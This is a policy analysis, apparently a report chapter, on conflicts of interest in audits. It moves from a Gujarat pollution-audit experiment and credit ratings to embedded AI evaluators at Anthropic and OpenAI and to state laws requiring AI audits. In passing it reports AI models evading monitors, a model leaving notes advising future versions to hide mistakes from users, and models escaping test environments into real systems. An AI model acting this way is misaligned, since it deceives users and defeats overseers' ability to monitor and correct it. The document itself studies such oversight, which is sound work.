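The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees whatever the report said. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
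- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Each set of readings has a one-in-five chance of being repeated by the engineers. If the checks are independent, an auditor who submits five sets has a 67 percent chance of having at least one repeated. With 15 sets, the chance is 96 percent.

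### More honest reports and cleaner water

Under the old rules, auditors reported that plants met the limits about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' measurements justified. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, to about five. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' dust readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings.

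In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets, the improvement was just as clear. The same firms reported more honestly under the reformed rules, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

However, many of these auditors seem to have deliberately reported numbers they had not measured, whereas the advisers in the company-valuation experiment apparently believed their own biased estimates. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence that better incentives can reduce deliberate misreporting, but weaker evidence that they would correct an honest reviewer who misjudges ambiguous evidence.

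Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal maximum of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network all four economists belong to, puts the overall reduction at 28 percent.

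Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. Part of the overall difference in pollution comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, and the lower figure is barely distinguishable from chance. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of heavy pollution.

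The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits led plants to pollute less mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they reported.

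### One package, four parts

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements all began together, and the sample was too small to test them separately.

When the accuracy bonus started a year later, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after declining during the first year. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if engineers had recently checked one of their other clients, perhaps because the auditors realized that these plants could be checked too.

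Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would want a reputation for leniency even if its reports might be checked. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe for a good report. An auditor assigned at random would have little reason to do the work if the fee did not cover its cost. This reasoning is persuasive, so a government that copies only one part may get much less than the 80 percent improvement.

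Governments have nevertheless copied only parts of the reform. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme includes no results and no reference to repeat measurements or accuracy bonuses. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that its effects could fade, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

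India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random. But they refer to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project, and leave the payment of fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest from how auditors are paid, though they ban other financial ties between auditors and the companies they check.

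### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. A better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this change to measure how ratings depend on who pays for them. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P before the switch, but S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that a general improvement in the bond market caused the rise.

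S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. This lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the issuers' money influenced the agency.

But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh, and the switch made them more informative. Both studies suggest that who pays affects the ratings, but they disagree about whether the change made ratings worse. In Gujarat, a second measurement a few days later could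 settle that kind of question, whereas bond researchers have to wait years to see which companies default.

American lawmakers also considered taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, included a provision on assigning agencies to rate complex products such as mortgage-backed securities. In December 2012, Securities and Exchange Commission staff recommended more research first, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The following year, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

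### A model's danger is harder to measure again

The Gujarat engineers could check an auditor because they used the same equipment and procedures at the same chimney or drain. Some tests of AI models are nearly as repeatable. A second team could rerun a set of jailbreak attempts or an automated coding test and compare scores. But the two teams would need to agree on the method, including the scaffold, or they could honestly report very different results.

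A determination usually also requires a judgment that nobody can check in this way. No instrument measures whether a model could replace a junior researcher within three months, or whether its safeguards are good enough. If a second reviewer disagrees with the first, it may be unclear which is wrong. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other could make matters worse, because they would earn more by guessing the usual answer than by reporting an unusual danger.

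Audits of carbon offsets have a similar problem. A project earns credits for preventing emissions, but nobody can directly observe the emissions that would otherwise have occurred. The project's developer hires the auditor. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) quotes a critic, Giles, who argues that auditors may unconsciously interpret evidence in their clients' favor.

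A related study examined 95 carbon projects that had passed the checks of the registry Verra and later ran into trouble. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers chose these projects, out of 2,485 registered, because they already knew the credits were overstated. That is a fair objection to using the sample to estimate how often auditors fail. A random set of repeat assessments, like the one in Gujarat, would give a much better estimate, provided that people agreed on how to do the second assessment.

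AI also has few qualified evaluators, whereas in Gujarat 42 audit firms worked in the first year and more wanted to join the reform than it could use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that AI auditors may come from a narrow group and may lack the capacity to do all the assessments a model needs. If only two or three organizations can test a model for a particular danger, each has a good chance of being assigned to the same developer again, even if the choice is random. An evaluator may also want other work from that developer or access to the developer's next model.

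Having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce such conflicts, but *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Private auditors might also get less access to evidence than a public authority would. These drawbacks matter, especially if a developer has to wait for an assessment before releasing a model. They are a reason to appoint evaluators before a model is ready, not to let the developer choose them.

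### Which parts AI developers could copy

The easiest part of the experiment to copy is taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Because there are so few evaluators, an independent body might have to match them to models by expertise and choose at random only when several are suitable. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, so assignments should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books. A fixed end date would limit the risk that a long relationship makes the evaluator lenient.

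Developers could also pay fixed fees into a common fund that covers the real cost of thorough testing. Several developers would have to contribute, because a fund that depended on one company would still risk losing its money. The size of the fee matters as much as who pays it, because a low fee encourages an evaluator to stop testing too early.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes further protections, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These would help, but false reports were common under Gujarat's old system even though it limited how long auditors could work with a client and threatened to disqualify dishonest ones. Rules about an auditor's outside ties cannot remove the main conflict if the developer can replace an auditor who gives an unwelcome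 answer.

Repeat measurements would need adjusting for AI, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and checking one in five would leave most of them unchecked. A second team could instead repeat a random fifth of the tests on every model, without telling the first team which ones. This would catch invented results and careless work, but it would not show whether the first team had chosen the right tests.

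A bonus for accuracy is the hardest part of the experiment to copy because it requires a known right answer, but one can be created. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An accreditation body could do something similar by training a model to hide a particular ability, giving the model to several evaluators and paying more to those who find the ability. That would test their skill and effort, but an evaluator that did well could still be lenient with a real model whose developer it wanted to please.

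## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer and has access to its internal systems, data and staff. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic soon chose the consulting company Accenture, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organizations. No known term of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release.

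Outsiders had tested AI models for years before this. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let them examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, and they tested GPT-5 before its release for dangers such as deception and hacking ability. But an evaluator who receives only the model cannot see how the company trained it, what the company's monitoring systems recorded or what worries its engineers. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 only because Anthropic had shared details that it left out of its public report.

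### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up with their models. He proposed embedded evaluators as a first step and said Anthropic would admit them whether or not its competitors did. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

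Amodei wanted the evaluators to check that a company follows its stated safety practices, to report incidents, and to help assess alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. They would study the training process as well as the finished model. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he described the evaluators as permanent and their access as ongoing and "employee-like".

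Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither he nor Anthropic's chief executive had published detailed terms. "Employee-like" could mean broad or limited access, because a new engineer and a head of research see very different things.

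### What evaluators asked for

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations tried to define the promise more precisely. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), contains five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI developers may not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay may not depend on its findings.
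- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should admit more than one organization and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may remove sensitive material within a limited time, and evaluators should be able to speak to its board directly.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator should not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding because of an unwelcome finding.
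- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, apart from customers' private data, and talk to staff one on one.

Several signatories work for evaluators, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, so they had an interest in developers buying or hosting more evaluation. But the conditions would also restrict how evaluators can earn money, so they do not serve only the evaluators' commercial interests.

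The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, but a developer could still pay an ordinary fee and drop the evaluator after an unwelcome report, as plants in Gujarat could drop an honest auditor. The signatories partly address this by asking for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report, but they do not specify who should provide the money.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had acquired, leads the work. Its team will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, including by trying to make the models misbehave. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, so that the team could watch models during training, follow decisions about their release and speak to staff.

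Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said the money is for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. The public therefore cannot tell how much will pay for people to examine Anthropic.

Accenture meets only some of the Forum's conditions. Anthropic does not own it, and it is large enough not to depend on one client. A $1 billion investment over five years would equal roughly 0.3 percent of its revenue, which is about $70 billion a year. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This seems to be the kind of other business that the Forum wanted to exclude. Accenture also earns money by helping companies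 use AI, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt its own sales.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it has acknowledged that in the long term the money for evaluation should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Stanciuc (2026) points out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic says the work is urgent and no such fund exists. That is a fair reason to start without one, but the company could have reduced the conflict of interest in the meantime by choosing an evaluator with which it had no other business.

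Anthropic was negotiating with METR and other organizations to try out parts of embedded evaluation at the evaluators' own expense, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic said in September that it would name more evaluators within weeks. None of them is confirmed to have begun embedded work. METR has separately been investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of real organizations.

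Accenture's team had published no known report by early December. Anthropic said in September that many details were still undecided, including what evaluators should see and how they should report it. Until a report or contract is published, outsiders have only the company's promise that the evaluators' access resembles an employee's.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The best-documented example of embedded evaluation began before either chief executive made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each sent one researcher. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms:

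- The researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff.
- OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.
- OpenAI received the full report, which was 61 pages long. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary.
- OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

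The outside evaluators found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but they did not verify this.

The pilot is good evidence that this kind of access is useful. In three weeks, two people found problems that OpenAI's own staff had either missed or not yet dealt with, and OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards. The public benefited much less. METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. In the meantime, OpenAI had declared its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, including monitoring, good enough for release, so outsiders learned about the weaknesses seven weeks after Astra came out. The findings may not apply to the version that monitored Astra, because the researchers tested the system as it stood in July and OpenAI was already expanding it,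 but nobody outside the company could ask about this before the release.

UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood did not intend the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent. They accepted stricter secrecy than in some earlier evaluations and said they expected more openness in future ones. That may have been sensible for a first attempt, but a reader of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a detail that would help attackers or one that would embarrass the company.

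Earlier in the year, METR had worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one after the developers had approved which confidential details it could include. It plans to repeat the exercise at regular intervals instead of waiting for new model releases. This schedule helps in judging safety triggers because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

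### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms that are public differ a lot between the four.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second test of its monitoring, agreed in outline | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Analysis of models' inner workings, to monitor and correct training |
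| Duration | Four months, with six people; no start date given | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Access to staff | Only employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | Not known | Only researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers; exact terms not known |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI removes confidential information; details not known | OpenAI removes confidential information; details not known | OpenAI removes confidential information; details not known |
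| Publication | Two reports, with limits on what Apollo can repeat from conversations with staff | May publish findings after redaction | May publish findings after redaction | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some for the public |
| Payment | Not known | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Not known | Not known |

Apollo has disclosed the most. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

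If a model can hide its reasoning, it might behave well in every test and still act differently later, so Apollo's verdict on detection affects how far the test results can be trusted. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could evade its monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI has also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

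To test the claims, Apollo can question versions of a model saved at different points in its training. It can also see what the model did during training, which actions earned a reward and, where available, the reasoning the model wrote down. This is far more access than an outside tester usually gets, but it covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk the company's security or expose its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, though Apollo may find it hard to tell why a document it has not seen was withheld.

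The rule on staff conversations is the most unusual. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that part of the monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact from other evidence or if OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when the only evidence is one person's word. Refusing to confirm the statement still has a drawback for OpenAI, because Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

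Apollo's redaction terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them, whereas METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Within a narrow area, METR's agreement lets it set its own priorities for studying the largest training run, examine saved versions of the model and look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. That proposal would have given outside researchers roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions.

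### The dispute over employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the assessors' access "very narrow". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she points out that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

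This matters because evaluators do not know in advance whom to ask. Suppose that five of 200 employees know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviewed 20 employees at random would have a 41 percent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, it will probably choose the people in charge of each project, and perhaps none of them will know. This could happen even if the company is not hiding anything, since its managers may not know about the problem either. An evaluator who could search internal messages might find the problem without interviewing anyone.

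An employee who has to involve the company before talking to an evaluator may decide not to talk. Similarly, some of Boeing's certifiers knew how to report undue pressure but feared the consequences.

OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The firings do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators. As a dismissed employee, Korbak had reasons to judge the company harshly, but he also knew better than most critics what access evaluators had needed.

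OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics have the better case on whether OpenAI kept its promise. An employee can usually talk to colleagues without asking the company to approve each one. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a limited trial, but Altman could have promised one in September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling an accord AI companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also thinks people should welcome the agreements,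 because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

Being forced to accept scrutiny is a matter of degree. Around the same time, California sued OpenAI over incidents in which the state said the company had lost control of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so OpenAI had strong reasons to show that it welcomed scrutiny. This also gives evaluators some bargaining power, at least while public attention lasts, because OpenAI would look bad if one of them walked out.

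### The evaluators' own conflicts of interest

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its work has a conflict of interest even if it takes no money. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. But much of the value of its work comes from access to unreleased models, and it would have much less to study if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped admitting it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. Evaluators have only a few developers to choose from, and a developer can replace one evaluator with another.

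The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's answer about funding does not address friendships or shared beliefs, which could make it too gentle with Anthropic or too hard on Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. METR's published work gives little sign of gentleness, since it found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. But that is only one case, and METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

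Goodfire's position is the most awkward. It studies the inner workings of AI models and will use its own software platform to do so at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Declining is a sign of independence, but a company that has received one such offer may expect another, and its owners would then have an interest in keeping the possible buyer happy. It is not public whether OpenAI pays for the current work.

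Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may well do more for safety than another critical report, but helping a company fix its models is different from telling the public whether they are safe. Someone who has spent months improving a training process has a stake in how it is judged, so escalation of commitment becomes a risk.

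Working inside a company could create a further bias, though the valuation experiment offers only weak evidence that meeting a client makes an adviser more favorable to that client. Amodei's permanent evaluators would know Anthropic's systems very well, but they would also spend years in close contact with its engineers. Evaluators could limit this risk by rotating their staff or having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

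### Fear of leaks and doubts about the science

Developers reasonably object to giving outsiders access to everything. CNA reports that they worry evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The small number of evaluators increases this risk, because the same person may work with several developers and can't forget the training methods they saw at one when they move to the next. METR has dealings with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Accenture's agreement lets it do similar work for other developers.

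The pilot at OpenAI suggests that companies can manage much of this risk without hiding the evidence. The two researchers read internal code, but only on devices that stayed in the building. Controls like these protect secrets but make the work somewhat less convenient. A list of approved employees also protects secrets, but it needs a stronger justification because it lets the company influence what evaluators find out.

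Evaluators also have doubts about their own methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to generalize test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. When several AI agents work together, more factors can affect the outcome, and it becomes harder to tell which factor caused it.

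Another obstacle is that AI agents produce far more records of their actions than people can read. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had a total of six days at OpenAI, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the evidence. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were overconfident. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, conclude that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents also need to be evaluated. They warn too that testing is becoming expensive, with some agents costing tens of thousands of dollars to test on a single hacking benchmark.

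These doubts apply much more to some tasks than to others. Nobody can reliably predict from tests how a new model will behave in the world, but an embedded evaluator can check whether monitoring was switched on, whether staff ran the tests the company described, or whether a report left out an inconvenient result. These checks require access more than advanced science. Amodei had this kind of checking in mind when he wrote that evaluators could work "at the level of nuts and bolts".

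Outside evaluators would still need to use judgment. An evaluator might confirm that Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and reported their answers correctly, yet disagree about whether the survey was a good way to rule out the trigger.

### No power to delay

Under the known terms, an embedded evaluator cannot make a determination, postpone one or block a release. Anthropic said that it would continue to train and release models while it works with evaluators, and that it remains responsible for their safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. OpenAI's management still makes the final decision, and the company has announced no change to this for its four assessors.

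Developers can also decide faster than evaluators can report. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first announced that the model might be Critical. Apollo's assessment will last four months, so even if it had started on the day of the announcement, it would end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI could have released several models by then. By early December, Apollo had published neither of its two reports, and no public findings were known from the other three assessors' new work.

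Evaluators could still influence a decision informally. METR will examine a training run and could warn OpenAI's staff about a problem before the company decides whether the resulting model has met a trigger. Executives would have a reason to take the warning seriously, because METR might publish it later if they went ahead anyway. That pressure is weaker if the company can redact the evidence and the report comes out after the release. Direct access to the board, which the Forum requested, would help more, because OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive before the release.

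There are good reasons not to give these evaluators a veto yet. Their methods are uncertain, some have business ties to the developers, and nobody has chosen them on the public's behalf. Developers would also have much more reason to pressure an evaluator who held a veto, as the FAA's engineers found when their managers sided with Boeing. Anthropic has argued separately that governments should have the authority to intervene when a company wants to deploy a system that poses significant risks. An embedded evaluator could give a government with that authority evidence that the developer had not selected, but for now it reports mainly to the company it is evaluating and, after redaction, to the public.

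## Laws that require outside audits of AI developers

A developer that invites in an embedded evaluator can set the terms and later end the arrangement, but a law can make outside scrutiny compulsory. In July 2026, Illinois became the first U.S. state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028. California already required these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In both states, the developer still decides whether its model has met a safety trigger. Neither state's law lets officials halt a model because it is too dangerous, but the European Commission can do so for models sold in the European Union.

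### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the most capable AI models. A less strict successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The central provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, its review of assessments before releasing a model or using it heavily inside the company, and its use of third parties. The law does not set the thresholds or choose the tests. The California Assembly Committee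 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The law therefore turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but the developer still writes the trigger, tests the model and decides whether the trigger has been met. The developer can also change the trigger without outside approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

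This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits in its framework to a halt whenever it cannot rule out a danger, while another writes that it "may consider" a halt. If each releases a model whose danger it cannot rule out, only the first has broken the law. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied already contained such qualifications when SB 53 introduced fines for breaking precise promises.

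SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, which is sensible because honest specialists often disagree about a new model. But people usually believe the conclusions they reach through motivated reasoning, so a developer could favor the convenient answer on every close question without making an illegal statement.

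California learns about internal models mainly from their developers. A developer sends the state's emergency office a summary of its own assessment of the risks from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. When it releases a model, it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement.

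An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Legislators scheduled the audits to start in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They later dropped the audits to satisfy opponents, and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

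Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that New York's amended RAISE Act shares a template with the California and Illinois laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires annual outside audits. The earlier laws rely on documents that the developers create themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

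### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of SB 53 and adds the audit requirement that California dropped. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it complied with the act's rules on frameworks, risk reports and public statements.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but the developer can still replace an auditor after an unwelcome report, as plants in Gujarat could. SB 315 does not limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

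The ban on financial interests may also be narrow. It would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it may not exclude a company that has a large joint business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

Illinois could have reduced this conflict without adding much administration. The act already requires large developers to share the state's cost of administering it. The state could have collected audit fees in the same way and assigned the auditors itself, as two of the four parts of the Gujarat reform did.

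The auditor gets much better access than most outside reviewers have had. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. But it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, much as OpenAI did in its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research.

The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describing any material deviations and recommending improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out their duties. At Anthropic, that would presumably cover the responsible scaling officer and the lack of a procedure for disagreements with the chief executive.

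The audit tests whether the developer followed the rules that apply to it, most of which the developer wrote. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test its framework required, or released a model without a promised safeguard. But if the company ran every test and then drew a doubtful conclusion, the auditor might have to report that it had complied.

The two questions overlap in some cases. The act prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could arguably examine whether a published rule-out was misleading. The auditor may also have to interpret an ambiguous framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's reading of its own rule was acceptable.

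Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and information that affects security, but must explain the redactions as far as it can. The act does not entitle the state to an unredacted copy, so officials may have to enforce the law without the information withheld from the public.

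The timing of an audit limits what it can prevent. If a developer wrongly cleared a model in February 2028 and the auditor finished that December, the public might not read about the mistake until January 2029, eleven months after the decision. By then the developer could have released several more models.

A developer that breaks its own framework or fails to have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like California's fines, these are tiny compared with the $1 billion cost of a halt in the first section's invented example. The audit probably matters more than the fines because it would give the attorney general, customers and investors evidence they could not otherwise get.

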